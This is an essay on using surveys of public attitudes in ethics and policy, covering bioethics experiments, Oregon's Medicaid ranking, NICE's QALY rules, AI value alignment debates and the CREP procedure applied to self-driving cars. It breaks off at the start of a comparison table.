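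The philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve used survey findings in a similar way, in a dispute about why we should help the worse off. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of how anyone else is doing. Egalitarians hold that it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. In one case, Jack has an equal chance of developing a slight impairment or a very severe one. Before he knows which, he must choose between a drug that would prevent the slight impairment and one that would make the very severe impairment less bad. Respondents are indifferent between the drugs. In a second case, half the people in a group will develop the slight impairment and half the very severe one, and doctors can treat only one half. Respondents strongly prefer to treat the severe cases. Otsuka and Voorhoeve argue that egalitarians can explain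 this shift and prioritarians can't, because only the group contains people who are worse off than others. A prioritarian could reply that respondents misjudged Jack's case. Reflective equilibrium permits this reply, because it lets us revise a judgement to fit a principle as well as the reverse.

Researchers can also ask respondents about a principle directly. Many who chose the younger patient may reject a rule that younger patients always come first, because it would put a 40-year-old ahead of a 41-year-old. Economists have found in experiments that people tend to act on an idea of fairness that includes reciprocity. Gustavsson and Lindblom infer from this that people's responses bear on which principles are acceptable. An age rule might do fairly well on reciprocity, since everyone it disadvantages in old age was protected by it when young. Using data to support principles is more controversial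 than using them to describe a practice. Ten of the 25 researchers in *Acceptable objectives of empirical research in bioethics* rejected developing and justifying moral principles as an aim of empirical work.

When people revise their judgements and principles in light of each other, they also rely on factual beliefs. Gustavsson and Lindblom warn against taking a judgement from a setting where its background assumptions hold and applying it in one where they fail. If respondents favoured the young because they assumed that young patients are more likely to survive, their answers are a poor guide to choosing between two patients with equal chances of survival.

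People can also make mistakes at this step. Gustavsson and Lindblom give the endowment effect as one example, in which someone values a coffee mug at $15 when she doesn't own it and at $20 when she does. They consider this a fallacy in decisions about health priorities. Respondents might show something similar if they favoured the younger patient less often when the older one was already in the bed. But many people believe that taking a bed away from a patient is worse than not offering it, so we would need a moral argument before calling this pattern a mistake. Interviews are useful here too, because people may suggest alternatives that a fixed-option questionnaire leaves out, such as priority for whoever has waited longest.

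The last step concerns the 30% who disagree. Surveys of public values rarely find unanimity, as Baker, Mason and colleagues (2021) note in *Public values and plurality in health priority setting*. Researchers can look for a principle that both sides could accept, perhaps a rule that considers age only when patients' chances of survival are equal.

Researchers can also study the conditions under which agreement lasts. Rawls thought that a principle of justice should be stable, meaning that it generates its own voluntary support over time. A rule that puts older patients last would fail this test if older taxpayers became unwilling to fund hospitals, or if doctors resigned because they would not apply it. Gustavsson and Lindblom treat stability as only one consideration among several. Stability can't be sufficient, because a prejudiced society could go on supporting a rule against red-haired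 patients for centuries.

Gustavsson and Lindblom don't say how much a finding should count in each role. Two people could therefore agree on everything the survey contributed and still disagree on whether hospitals may favour the young. Savulescu and colleagues propose a procedure, CREP, partly to address this problem.

### Studying what causes a judgement

Some bioethicists try to decide how much a judgement should count by finding out what causes it. Their field, experimental philosophical bioethics (or "bioxphi"), borrows its methods from psychology. Researchers usually give two groups stories that differ in one detail. One group might read about a 75-year-old who needs the last hospital bed, and the other about a 45-year-old in the same condition. Because the researchers assign people at random, they can attribute a difference between the groups' average answers to the patient's age.

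In *Experimental philosophical bioethics and normative inference*, Earp, Lewis and colleagues (2021) distinguish four ways to draw a normative conclusion from such results. They call these parsimony, debunking, triangulation and pluralism.

Under parsimony, a moral claim gains some weight if the relevant people consistently make the corresponding judgement. John Beverley and James Beebe, for example, asked why a parent seems responsible for donating tissue to a dying child. Respondents' answers depended mainly on whether the parent was the only person able to help, and much less on the biological tie. A philosopher who thinks the biological tie creates the responsibility then needs to explain this result. Earp and colleagues stress that this weight may be small and that other considerations can defeat it.

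Parsimony seems to give some weight even to the majority that would deny intensive care to red-haired patients. A defender can answer that prejudiced judgements are unreliable and so have no weight. This is a good answer, but parsimony then depends on a way of identifying unreliable judgements, which debunking is meant to provide.

Triangulation is for when experts and the public disagree. Roseanna Sommers found that lay people tend to think someone can give meaningful consent even when deceived, whereas medical law treats such consent as invalid. The difference matters because lay people sit on juries. A government could instruct jurors in the legal concept, change the law, or do both. We can't decide which to do from the disagreement alone, so Earp and colleagues suggest asking what purpose the concept of consent serves.

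Pluralism applies when conflicting judgements all seem reliable and we have no other good reason to prefer one. Ivars Neiders and Vilius Dranseika described the process of dying in stages and asked people at which stage they would want a doctor to declare them dead. Preferences varied widely, but most people chose one of three definitions that bioethicists already discuss, two based on loss of brain function and one on loss of heart and lung function. If we think people should choose their own definition, the study helps us decide which options to offer. Pluralism is much less helpful for allocating the last bed, because two patients who each follow their own rule may both claim it.

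### Debunking and its missing premise

A debunking argument discredits a judgement by exposing its cause. In the form that Earp and colleagues give, it runs:

1. Factor F substantially influences the psychological process that produces a judgement.
2. If F substantially influences that process, the judgement is unreliable.
3. So the judgement is unreliable.

Earp and other researchers, for example, showed adults the same video of a young child having a finger pricked for a blood sample. Some heard that the child was called Samuel and others Samantha. Those who heard "Samuel" thought the child was in more pain. If a doctor proposed treating boys' pain more aggressively than girls' after the same injury, based on impressions like these, we would have a reason to distrust the proposal.

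Attempts to debunk a lay attitude can also fail. Lay people tend to say that a doctor who ends treatment against a patient's wishes kills the patient, and that one who follows the patient's wishes lets the patient die. Many bioethicists instead draw the line between acting and refraining from action. David Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues found that doctors and medical students judged such cases in much the same way as lay people. Medical ignorance is therefore not a good reason to distrust the lay view, though there may be other reasons.

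The obvious objection is that an experiment can support line 1 but not line 2. Earp and colleagues themselves call line 2 a "bridging normative premise". Before we can discredit a judgement by showing that something influenced it, we have to decide that the influence is morally irrelevant. Earp and colleagues imagine a survey in which respondents prefer to save women over men. The respondents could be biased, or they could be trying to correct an imbalance in a society where men greatly outnumber women. Researchers could test the second explanation by asking about a society in which women outnumber men. If the preference disappeared, we would know more about the respondents' reasons, but we would still have to decide whether correcting the imbalance is a good reason to let a man die.

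The same difficulty arises with age. An experiment might show that age strongly affects which patient respondents give the bed to. Someone who thinks age is irrelevant will conclude that the judgement is biased, while someone who thinks everyone deserves a chance at a full life will conclude that respondents noticed something important. The experiment can't settle their disagreement. Debunking works best when both sides already agree that an influence, such as the order in which the survey listed the two patients, is irrelevant. Even then, it shows only that the judgement is unreliable. The judgement might still be true, and a separate argument could support it.

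*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines debunking arguments, which use the evolutionary origins of our values to question whether we should trust those values, and so whether we should give them to machines. Suppose people favour the young because doing so helped our ancestors pass on their genes. This origin discredits the preference only if we also assume that a tendency which evolved for this reason is unlikely to track what is right, and that assumption needs its own defence.

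### The argument from democratic legitimacy

Some people would use public values only to break ties, so that a hospital with no moral reason to prefer one of two allocations would choose the one that most people favour. *Justification of principles for healthcare priority setting* gives two reasons for caution. First, public values may already have helped to produce the tie, in which case the hospital would be counting them twice. Second, supporters of the proposal have to explain why agreement with the public matters. They will probably appeal to democracy, but if democracy is valuable, it is strange to give it a role only when everything else is equal.

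A rule about intensive-care beds applies to everyone who might need one, and people disagree about what it should be. The appeal to democracy is that if a few ethicists impose their own answer, they exercise power over people who may reasonably reject it. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI alignment, the task of making AI systems act according to human intentions or values. People and theories disagree so much that it is rational to be uncertain which norms are correct. Developers therefore can't justify a system's norms simply by showing that they are correct, and they risk giving some people illegitimate authority over others. A democratic procedure might justify the norms politically even though nobody has proved them correct.

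This argument supports giving people a say in the decision, but it does not show that the majority's view is true. A woman who votes against an age rule and loses can accept that the hospital may now apply it, while still believing it is unjust and campaigning to change it.

A survey also gives people much less of a say than a vote does. Respondents usually don't decide anything, and they can't change the questions or replace the researchers. Many people affected by the decision are never surveyed. A company that polls the public collects information that a legitimate procedure could use, but the poll is not itself such a procedure. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion about three ways of aligning AI: crowdsourcing moral judgements, training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and training it to follow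 a written set of principles. They argue that where people reasonably disagree, none of these methods provides enough evidence that a controversial answer is true or makes that answer politically legitimate.

There is still a good case for consulting the public. *Attitudes toward pharmacological cognitive enhancement* reports Schicktanz and colleagues' argument that ethicists who avoid public opinion will miss important ideas and be suspected of bias. *Justice After Identity* (2026) takes a similar middle position on AI, treating human preferences as evidence relevant to alignment but "not its final standard".

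### Two limited roles for surveys in AI

In *Descriptive AI Ethics*, Lima and Cha (2021) want surveys to inform the debate about the "responsibility gap", which arises because it may be impossible to trace responsibility to any particular person when a system that learns for itself harms someone. They propose a loop in which philosophers raise questions and hypotheses, researchers test them on the public, and philosophers use the results to refine their proposals for designing and regulating AI.

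In one survey, people assigned some blame to automated systems, though less than to humans. They also wanted to punish these systems, while recognising that punishment would not work. A legislator can't enact this combination of views, but it may reveal a need that the law should meet in another way, for example by making sure that somebody apologises to the victim and pays compensation. The survey helps to find the problem, but the solution requires further argument.

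Lima and Cha also want public input because companies have an incentive to ignore it and to use their systems as shields against liability. They suggest that universities and public bodies should lead research on public opinion. Their proposal is less clear about what philosophers should do when they think the public is mistaken. Lima and Cha want designers to embed the public's values in AI systems, but their loop includes no test of which values deserve to be embedded.

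Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022), in *What Should AI See?*, studied a choice that most drivers would not recognise as a moral one. A self-driving car's vision system estimates the probability that an object belongs to each of several classes, such as "road" or "human". By default it settles on the most probable class, which amounts to treating all mistakes as equally bad. Engineers can instead assign a cost to each mistake and have the system choose the class *k* with the lowest expected cost:

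Expected cost of *k* = Σ c(k, y) × p(y), summed over all classes *y*

where p(y) is the probability that the object really belongs to class *y*, and c(k, y) is the cost of calling it *k* if it does. Suppose the system gives "road" a probability of 51% and "human" 49%. By default it chooses "road". If mistaking a human for road is 1,000 times as bad as the opposite mistake, the expected cost of choosing "road" is 0.49 × 1,000 = 490, and that of choosing "human" is 0.51 × 1 = 0.51. The system then chooses "human" and the car can brake.

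Chan and colleagues showed 520 people pictures of street scenes to find out how much weight the public thought a car's mistakes in recognizing objects should carry. Participants rated each mistake on a scale from 1 to a million, where 1 meant no worse than mistaking a car for a bus. The researchers randomly assigned them to answer as either the car's passenger or someone outside it. Those answering as outsiders rated mistaking a human for road about six times as severe as those answering as passengers did.

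Chan and colleagues then put the answers into a vision system and tested it on recorded street scenes. Within the braking distance of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the system overlooked 745 people with the default rule, 534 with the passengers' costs and 607 with the outsiders' costs. The outsiders' costs led it to overlook more people than the passengers' costs did, even though the outsiders considered overlooking a human worse. This happened because only the relative size of the costs matters, and the outsiders had also given higher costs to mistaking other things for humans. The outsiders probably didn't foresee this, and several participants complained that the task was too complicated for non-experts.

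Chan and colleagues neither recommend nor reject using these costs in real cars. They suggest that future surveys show participants the consequences of their answers, such as how many pedestrians a car would miss. Their study also showed that a standard technical setting involves a moral choice, the kind of discovery Salloch and colleagues hope to see from exploratory research.

Surveys of this kind could play a modest role within rules already justified on other grounds. The German ethics commission had already said that cars should accept damage to property if this prevents injury to people. An engineer can't work out from that principle how many false alarms to tolerate for each extra pedestrian detected, and a car that brakes constantly for shadows would be useless. Informed members of the public could reasonably help set that number. But a regulator would still have to decide whether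 to use the answers people gave as passengers or those they gave as outsiders. Averaging the two would settle this only by assuming that both points of view deserve equal weight.

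## What happened when health policy was built on public preferences?

Chan and colleagues put survey answers into a car's vision system only as an experiment. In 1990 the US state of Oregon used survey answers in a real health programme. Officials asked residents by telephone how bad various illnesses and disabilities would be, entered the answers in a formula, and used it to rank the treatments the state might pay for. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's National Health Service on what to fund, also uses a formula that includes the public's answers, but its committees don't have to accept the result.

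### Oregon's survey and formula

Oregon's plan concerned Medicaid, which uses federal and state money to pay for the health care of people on low incomes. Perry and Hotze (2011), in *Oregon’s Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services*, link the plan to the death in December 1987 of Coby Howard, a seven-year-old who needed a bone marrow transplant that Medicaid in Oregon no longer covered. John Kitzhaber, a state senator and former emergency doctor, argued that thousands of poor Oregonians lacked even basic care. The legislature decided to cover everyone below the federal poverty line but limit which treatments they could receive under the plan. An eleven-member Health Services Commission would rank the treatments, and legislators would then decide how far down the list they could afford to go.

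Congress asked its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to examine the plan. In *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, Terdal (2024) gave Oregon's legislature the OTA's 1992 evaluation and the federal government's objections from the same year.

In the telephone survey, 1,001 residents scored 29 symptoms and limitations from 0 ("as bad as death") to 100 (good health), imagining each one as permanent. The commission turned the average scores into weights, each the share of perfect health that a problem takes away. Wearing glasses had a weight of 0.055, and having to be in bed or in a wheelchair controlled by someone else had a weight of 0.560. Clinicians then estimated how likely patients were to have each problem five years later, with and without treatment. The table gives the OTA's worked example, surgery for chronic ear infection.

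| Outcome after five years | Value | Chance without surgery | Chance with surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0 | 15% | 1% |
| Limited recreation and trouble thinking clearly | 0.571 | 25% | 5% |
| Ear pain or trouble hearing | 0.783 | 10% | 3% |
| Perfect health | 1 | 50% | 91% |
| Average value | | 0.721 | 0.962 |

The net benefit of the surgery is the difference between the two averages, 0.241. The commission then calculated

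Cost per year of perfect health = C / (NB × D)

where C is the cost of the treatment, NB its net benefit and D the number of years the benefit lasts. The surgery cost $1,500 and its benefit lasted 69 years, so each year of perfect health cost about $90. The lower this figure, the higher the treatment's place on the list.

Oregon's commission released a preliminary ranking of 1,600 services and conditions in May 1990, as Education Week's *Child Advocates Take Aim at Ore. Health-Care Plan* (1990) reported. Some results were absurd. According to Perry and Hotze, the state might have paid for tooth caps but not for emergency appendicitis surgery.

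The formula can produce a ranking like this even when the data are accurate. Suppose a cap costs $50 and improves a patient's health by 0.1 for five years, which comes to $100 per year of perfect health. An operation that costs $6,000 and gives a dying patient 50 years of perfect health comes to $120 per year, so the cap ranks higher. For the price of the operation, the state could cap 120 teeth and gain 60 years of perfect health, ten more than the operation provides. A strict utilitarian might accept that, but the commissioners didn't, and I suspect few of the survey's respondents would have either. The formula supplied the bridging premise that many small benefits can outweigh a life, which nobody had asked the respondents about.

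Poor data may also have been to blame. *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) compared Oregon's lists with published estimates of cost-effectiveness, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation was −0.08 for the 1990 list, even though the commission had ranked it by cost-effectiveness, and 0.39 for the 1991 list, which the commissioners revised by hand. The appendicitis result is therefore weak evidence against ranking by cost-effectiveness in general, because Oregon may have measured cost-effectiveness badly.

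Oregon's survey weights made being overweight or having acne (0.215) nearly twice as bad as losing consciousness from seizures, blackouts or coma (0.114). An appendix to the OTA's evaluation, *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* (1992), suggests why this error occurred. Respondents rated seizures only for someone who was already in a hospital or nursing home, in a bed or wheelchair, and needed help to eat. The commission subtracted their score for this life with seizures from their score for the same life without them, and the difference was small because the life already seemed so bad. The formula could therefore rank acne as worse than a coma even if no respondent thought so. An earlier survey in California, which calculated its weights differently, gave seizures a weight of 0.407.

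### The commissioners' revisions

The commissioners gave up ranking by cost-effectiveness and issued a new list of 709 pairs of conditions and treatments on May 1, 1991. They sorted the pairs into 17 categories and ranked the categories, putting treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery at the top and those that barely improve quality of life at the bottom. Within each category they ranked treatments by net benefit, so the survey still had some influence. Finally, they reviewed the list line by line and moved whatever seemed out of place. The legislature agreed to pay for the first 587 lines.

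Commission staff estimated that the last step had moved about a quarter of the treatments. The OTA found that it had moved 53% of them by at least 25 lines and 24% by at least 100. It also found that 30 treatments had gained coverage as a result and 30 had lost it. For example, the commissioners moved medical therapy for hepatorenal syndrome, a form of kidney failure, from line 166 to line 606. Many clinicians consider the condition untreatable, so the change was probably sensible. But with so many corrections, the order of the list depended mainly on the judgement of the eleven commissioners. The OTA concluded that net benefit, the part of the calculation that used the survey, had surprisingly little effect on the final ranking.

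The commissioners also overruled the public directly. Respondents rated having to take prescribed medicine or follow a prescribed diet as a loss of 0.123 of perfect health. The commission changed this to zero, partly because it did not consider taking medicine a serious problem and partly to avoid counting the same illness twice. Both reasons are plausible, but a commission that can replace answers it disagrees with is treating the survey as advice and should say so.

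The commissioners also had public views from 47 community meetings, which about 1,000 people attended. Roughly two-thirds of them worked in health care. Participants sorted nine kinds of care into "essential", "very important" and "important", but nobody tabulated the results, so it is hard to check how closely the commissioners followed the public when ranking their 17 categories.

The telephone survey had a more representative sample, but it covered the whole state, while the list applied to people on Medicaid, so most respondents were helping to set priorities for other people's care. In addition, 38% of respondents, including half of those in poverty, gave at least one illogical answer, such as scoring life in a wheelchair with an additional disability higher than life in a wheelchair without one. Discarding these respondents would have excluded a disproportionate number of the people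 the plan was for. The commission kept them, which left their apparent mistakes in the averages.

### The federal government's objection

Oregon needed federal permission to use the list because the federal government shared the cost of Medicaid. The Department of Health and Human Services refused on August 3, 1992, citing the Americans with Disabilities Act, which had taken effect the month before. In the papers that Terdal reproduces, the department says the list relied substantially on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than other people's.

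The department argued that the telephone survey had recorded stereotypes about disability, a worry that has since come up in the debate over driverless cars. The OTA's figures support this. The 922 respondents who had never needed a walker or a wheelchair they could control themselves thought needing one took away 0.385 of perfect health, while the 78 who had needed one put the loss at 0.238. Ratings from people with and without experience differed by a statistically significant amount for twelve of the symptoms and limitations, and in all twelve the people with experience gave the milder rating.

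The survey didn't necessarily work against disabled people at every point. An operation that saves a patient's life but leaves her using a wheelchair has a net benefit of 0.615 based on the answers of people without experience, and 0.762 based on the answers of people with it. An operation that prevents someone from needing a wheelchair has a net benefit of 0.385 on the first set of answers and 0.238 on the second. If the people with experience were right, those without it gave too much priority to preventing disability and too little to saving people who would live with a disability.

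The department's other argument would still have applied if the survey had asked different people. Even with weights from people who had used a wheelchair or walker, saving someone who will need one counts for only 0.762 times as much as saving someone who will recover fully. The department also objected that the commissioners had moved treatments by hand partly on the basis of "quality of life" and "ability to function". It told Oregon to redo the ranking without the survey or these two factors.

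A defender of Oregon could reply that if losing the ability to walk doesn't make a life worse, there is little reason to pay for hip replacements. It is hard to count the benefit of preventing a disability without valuing the survival of disabled people less. A more accurate survey can't resolve this, because people who agree on all the weights can still disagree about how to use them.

The department and the OTA also gave different impressions of how much the survey mattered. The department cited Oregon's own analysis, which found that replacing all the survey's values with 0.5 would move more than 120 services at least 30 lines, and one of them 161 lines. The OTA calculated how the list, before the hand adjustments, would change if the commission used only the answers of people with experience of each problem. Only six treatments would have crossed the coverage cutoff at line 587, three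 in each direction, though those changes would still matter to the patients who need them. Both findings can be true because a treatment can move many lines without gaining or losing coverage.

Perry and Hotze report that the federal government eventually approved the plan. Oregon has kept revising its list, and a method in use since January 2008 puts more emphasis on prevention and chronic disease, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013). The argument about disability continued, and in 2024 a committee of the Oregon House voted for a bill to ban the use of the quality-adjusted life year (QALY) in ranking services.

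### NICE and the QALY

A QALY is a year of life in full health, or a longer period in worse health that is equally valuable. To calculate QALYs, we multiply time by a weight that is 1 for full health and 0 for a state as bad as death. NICE, which the government founded in 1999, has preferred to take these weights from the general public rather than patients. For most of its history, it relied on a 1993 survey in which about 3,000 British adults valued health states described by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression.

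The survey used a "time trade-off", in which a respondent considers ten years in some state of health and decides how many years in full health would be just as good. If she says six, the state has a weight of 0.6 for her. Researchers use many people's answers to estimate an average weight for each state.

Suppose a new cancer drug costs £20,000 more than the existing treatment and gives patients nine extra months at a weight of 0.6. They gain 0.45 QALYs, at about £44,400 per QALY. For many years NICE's normal limit was between £20,000 and £30,000, so the drug would have looked too expensive. If patients spent the same nine months at a weight of 0.9, they would gain 0.675 QALYs at about £29,600 each, just within the limit. The public's opinion of life with a disease can determine whether a drug looks affordable, even when the price and the extra time are the same. The US government had objected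 to a very similar feature of Oregon's list.

At NICE, unlike in Oregon's first attempt, a committee then considers the estimate, hears from clinicians and patients, and can recommend a drug above the usual limit if it has good reasons. Littlejohns, Kieslich and colleagues (2019), one of whom was NICE's founding clinical director, argue for this kind of judgement in *Creating sustainable health care systems*. They say that estimates of cost-effectiveness have to be weighed together with social values such as fairness and non-discrimination.

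### The Citizens Council and treatments at the end of life

NICE set up a Citizens Council in 2002 to advise it on social values. The council had thirty members of the public, who met for a few days at a time to hear from experts and discuss a question. NICE asked them about general issues, such as whether a patient's age should affect priority, rather than about particular drugs. The council advised that age should matter only where it affects a treatment's likely benefits or risks.

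Littlejohns and colleagues point out that institutions often leave it unclear whether the public is there to add perspectives or votes. The Citizens Council added perspectives. In 2006 most of its members supported a "rule of rescue", under which NICE would sometimes spend more than usual to save an identifiable person in immediate danger of death. NICE declined to adopt the rule because other patients would go without care. Littlejohns and colleagues explain that this argument is hard to make in public because newspapers can report on a patient who is refused a drug, but nobody knows which patients would lose out if the health service paid for it.

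In January 2009, after an outcry over expensive cancer drugs, NICE introduced an exception that let its committees give extra weight to a treatment if patients normally had less than 24 months to live and it was likely to extend their lives by at least three months. In practice this raised the limit to about £50,000 per QALY, roughly the same as multiplying the QALYs by 1.7. The cancer drug that provided 0.45 QALYs would then count as providing 0.765, at about £26,100 each, and fall within the normal limit.

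Polling the public might not have settled whether this exception was fair. In *The ethical canary*, Charlton and DiStefano note that researchers have found reasonable disagreement on a range of moral questions about health priorities, citing among others a study on whether life-extending treatments for terminal illnesses are a special case. They argue that an institution can't resolve a question by appealing to public opinion when the public is divided on it.

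NICE replaced the exception with a severity rule in 2022. The rule compares the QALYs patients can expect under existing treatment with those of people of the same age and sex without the disease. A treatment's QALYs count 1.2 times if patients lose at least 85% of their expected QALYs or at least 12 in total, and 1.7 times if they lose at least 95% or at least 18. A 30-year-old who could have expected 40 more QALYs but will have only 20 because of a chronic illness qualifies for the 1.7 weight. She qualifies even if she will live for decades, which would have ruled her out under the old exception.

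NICE set the numbers in this rule so that it would give about as much extra weight overall as the old one. It did not get them from a survey, so even if most people favour giving priority to severe disease, their answers did not determine how much priority it gets.

### Testing decisions against past practice

Charlton and DiStefano propose evaluating such an institution by checking whether its decisions cohere with its own policies and past decisions, which requires no polling. They call this limited form of reflective equilibrium "narrow" because it covers the institution's principles and judgements but not the wider moral theories that might support them.

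To carry out the check, a researcher sorts an institution's commitments into four types, from most general to most specific. Values are broad aims, such as justice. Principles are the ways the institution will pursue those aims, such as treating similar cases similarly. Standards are accepted ways of applying the principles, such as a limit on cost per QALY. Judgements are the conclusions the institution reaches in particular cases. The researcher then looks for conflicts within and between these types.

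Charlton and DiStefano imagine a US insurer committed to fairness and efficiency. It covers a cancer drug that fails its cost-effectiveness standard, although it has rejected similar drugs. This decision conflicts with both principles. The insurer can reverse the decision, or it can amend its principles or standards if it has a morally reliable reason to. If it does neither, a patient whose drug it rejected has a good complaint, and she doesn't need to show that the public agrees with her.

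Part of the federal government's case against Oregon concerned liver transplants. Oregon's list covered them for cirrhosis (line 366) but not for cirrhosis caused by alcohol (line 690). The government could see no medical reason for the difference, such as a lower chance of success. It suggested that Oregon instead follow Medicare, the federal programme for older people, and require evidence that the patient had enough social support to help with alcohol rehabilitation.

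A critic could have tested NICE's end-of-life exception in the same way. If dying patients deserved extra weight because they were so badly off, then a 30-year-old who would lose half her expected QALYs seemed to deserve it too. The severity rule removes most of this conflict. But NICE could also have removed it by abolishing extra weights, and the coherence test gives no reason to prefer either solution. Public attitudes might be one useful consideration in choosing between the two coherent policies.

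The obvious objection is that an institution can be consistently wrong. An insurer that had always refused to treat red-haired patients could coherently refuse the next one. Charlton and DiStefano accept that coherence isn't sufficient for moral justification, and they also exclude morally implausible judgements, such as allocating care by race. This rules out the insurer's refusal, but only by using a moral standard that doesn't come from its past practice. The exclusion helps less with disputed questions. If an institution had undervalued disabled people's lives for years without anyone finding this implausible, a new decision that did the same would pass both tests.

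For this reason, the test is more useful for finding faults than for approving decisions. Charlton and DiStefano compare it to a canary in a coal mine, because persistent incoherence is a sign that something is wrong, perhaps that commercial or political pressure has influenced the decisions. They would have more confidence in a coherent set of decisions if the decision-makers were impartial, had varied experience, and had considered the public's views fairly.

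The test also depends on institutions explaining their decisions. If a commissioner records why he moved a treatment up 100 lines, critics can ask whether the same reason applies to other treatments. They have much less to compare if he records only the new position.

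## How can public attitudes and ethical theory be combined in one procedure?

If public attitudes are to help us choose between two coherent policies, we need a procedure, such as CREP, for weighing those attitudes against ethical theory. Savulescu and colleagues designed CREP for new technologies, where regulators have few past decisions to compare. They argue for it by rejecting two extremes: programming self-driving cars to do whatever the public prefers, and relying on moral theory alone.

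### The case for each extreme

The best argument for following the public starts from philosophers' disagreement about which moral theory is right. Self-driving cars will put all road users at some risk, so everyone who uses a road has a claim to help decide how the cars distribute that risk. Many philosophers also think a moral intuition has more support if people in very different cultures share it, and the Moral Machine experiment found some preferences nearly everywhere.

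But a regulator who took this view would soon need a standard other than popularity. Awad and colleagues suggested building on the three strongest preferences, but the strength of these preferences varies by region. Users in the Eastern cluster favoured law-abiding pedestrians more strongly than young ones, and those in the Southern cluster favoured people of high status nearly as strongly as the young. The website also left out ethnicity, religion and nationality. Smaller studies have found that many people would save a compatriot before a foreigner, and that some people discriminate by race. If the Moral Machine had revealed a strong preference for saving one's own ethnic group, no decent regulator would have programmed it into cars.

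The philosopher Peter Singer would disregard our judgements about particular cases altogether. He thinks they probably derive from "discarded religious systems", "warped views of sex and bodily functions" and customs that helped groups survive in conditions that no longer exist. On this view, the Moral Machine's results should not influence how cars behave.

The philosopher John Harris calls the Moral Machine "useless" and finds it "outrageous in the extreme" that sampled preferences might decide who lives. In a passage that Savulescu (2025) quotes with approval in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, Harris says that anyone who solves a moral dilemma has to give persuasive reasons for preferring one outcome. This is a strong objection to the first extreme. A carmaker who has to explain to a widow why its car hit her husband can't just tell her that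 most visitors to a website preferred to spare the other pedestrian.

A regulator who relies on theory alone has to pick a theory, and she may pick the one that suits her prejudices. Savulescu and colleagues add that many ethical theories, perhaps all, rest on intuitions, and that in practice these are the intuitions of a few philosophers with unusual lives. They call the resulting risk "the tyranny of the unusual few". Experiments also suggest that the wording of a case sways philosophers too.

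Singer could answer that his theory needs only a very general principle, such as that everyone's suffering counts equally, and that this principle doesn't have the suspect origins of our reactions to particular cases. Savulescu and colleagues don't refute him. They openly assume that intuitions about cases can justify a moral view. CREP's bridging premise depends on this assumption, which most moral philosophers share and Singer rejects.

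Savulescu and colleagues also consider letting each buyer program her own car. In an earlier study by members of the Moral Machine team, 76% of participants wanted cars to save as many lives as possible. But when participants rated from 1 to 100 how willing they would be to buy different cars, a car that protected them and their families scored 50 and one that might sacrifice them scored 19. If everyone bought the protective car, everyone would face more danger from other people's cars, so Savulescu and colleagues conclude that governments need to set a common rule.

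### How CREP works

CREP has five steps. A regulator first collects people's attitudes, mainly through large surveys, with smaller citizens' juries where these are feasible.

She then screens the answers. Savulescu and colleagues would exclude answers that depend on a respondent's mood or on the wording of a question, and correct for gaps between what people say and what they do. Respondents should understand the facts and have time to reflect, and the sample should represent the whole population. Few survey respondents meet Rawls's conditions for a considered judgement, so screening has to serve as a substitute.

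In the third step, a group of deliberators compares the remaining attitudes with several ethical theories, as well as narrower principles, professional guidelines and declarations. Survey answers rarely come with reasons, so the deliberators try to find out whether there are good reasons for them. Savulescu and colleagues prefer to choose theories by their standing among moral philosophers rather than their popularity with the public, because popular views can be pernicious. But they would avoid giving great weight to theories unrelated to what the public thinks.

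The deliberators then work out what the comparison implies for policy. They have strong reason to let an attitude shape the policy if it is widespread and fits most of the theories. They should drop an attitude that conflicts with most reasonable theories, however popular it is. Finally, they submit their policy to the democratic process, which can still reject it.

Savulescu and colleagues give two reasons for caring how many theories support a policy. One is legitimacy, because people who disagree about ethics can each accept the policy on their own grounds. The other, which they admit is more controversial, is moral uncertainty. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 40% chance that utilitarianism is correct and a 30% chance for each of two rivals. A policy that fits utilitarianism and one of the rivals then has a 70% chance of fitting the correct theory.

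The table compares CREP with reflective equilibrium as philosophers usually practise it.

| | Rawls's method | CREP |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberators | In principle any competent judge, in practice usually a professional ethicist | Policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, scientists and members of the public |
| Judgements they start from | Their own | The public's, after screening |
| Theories they consider | Mainly those they already accept | Several competing theories, plus principles, guidelines and declarations |
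| Output | Justified judgements and revised principles | A policy for the democratic process |
| Iteration | Repeated | Limited |

The last two rows make a large difference. In Rawls's method, a judgement we are sure of can force us to revise a principle, as when the doctor with two nearly identical patients amended her rule to allow a lottery. CREP keeps the theories fixed and uses them to accept or reject the public's attitudes. The adjustment mostly goes one way, so "equilibrium" is not quite the right word for it. This is practical, because a regulator can't wait for philosophers to settle on a theory, but it also means that public attitudes can do little to improve the theories.

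### The Moral Machine under three theories

Savulescu and colleagues illustrate CREP with three preferences found in the Moral Machine experiment, for saving more lives, the young, and women. They add a preference for saving people without disabilities, which the experiment did not test. They compare all four with three ethical theories. Kantian ethics, as they describe it, requires us to respect everyone's dignity equally and never to sacrifice some people's rights for the good of others. Utilitarianism favours whatever produces the most well-being. Contractualism, in a simplified version of Rawls's theory, favours the rule we would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which of the people affected we would be.

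Suppose a car must hit either one person or five. A utilitarian saves the five. A contractualist imagines being equally likely to be any of the six, so her chance of survival is 5/6 if the rule is to save the five and 1/2 if the choice is random. The philosopher John Taurek argued that we should toss a coin in cases like this, because only a coin toss gives each person an equal chance. Savulescu and colleagues treat his view as the strict form of the Kantian view.

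For age, suppose we can save either a 20-year-old who would live another 60 years or a 60-year-old who would live another 20. Behind the veil of ignorance, we have an equal chance of being either person. We can expect 30 more years if the rule is to save the younger person, 20 if it is to toss a coin, and 10 if it is to save the older one. Utilitarians also favour the 20-year-old, whereas age is irrelevant on the Kantian view.

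| | Public | Kantian | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
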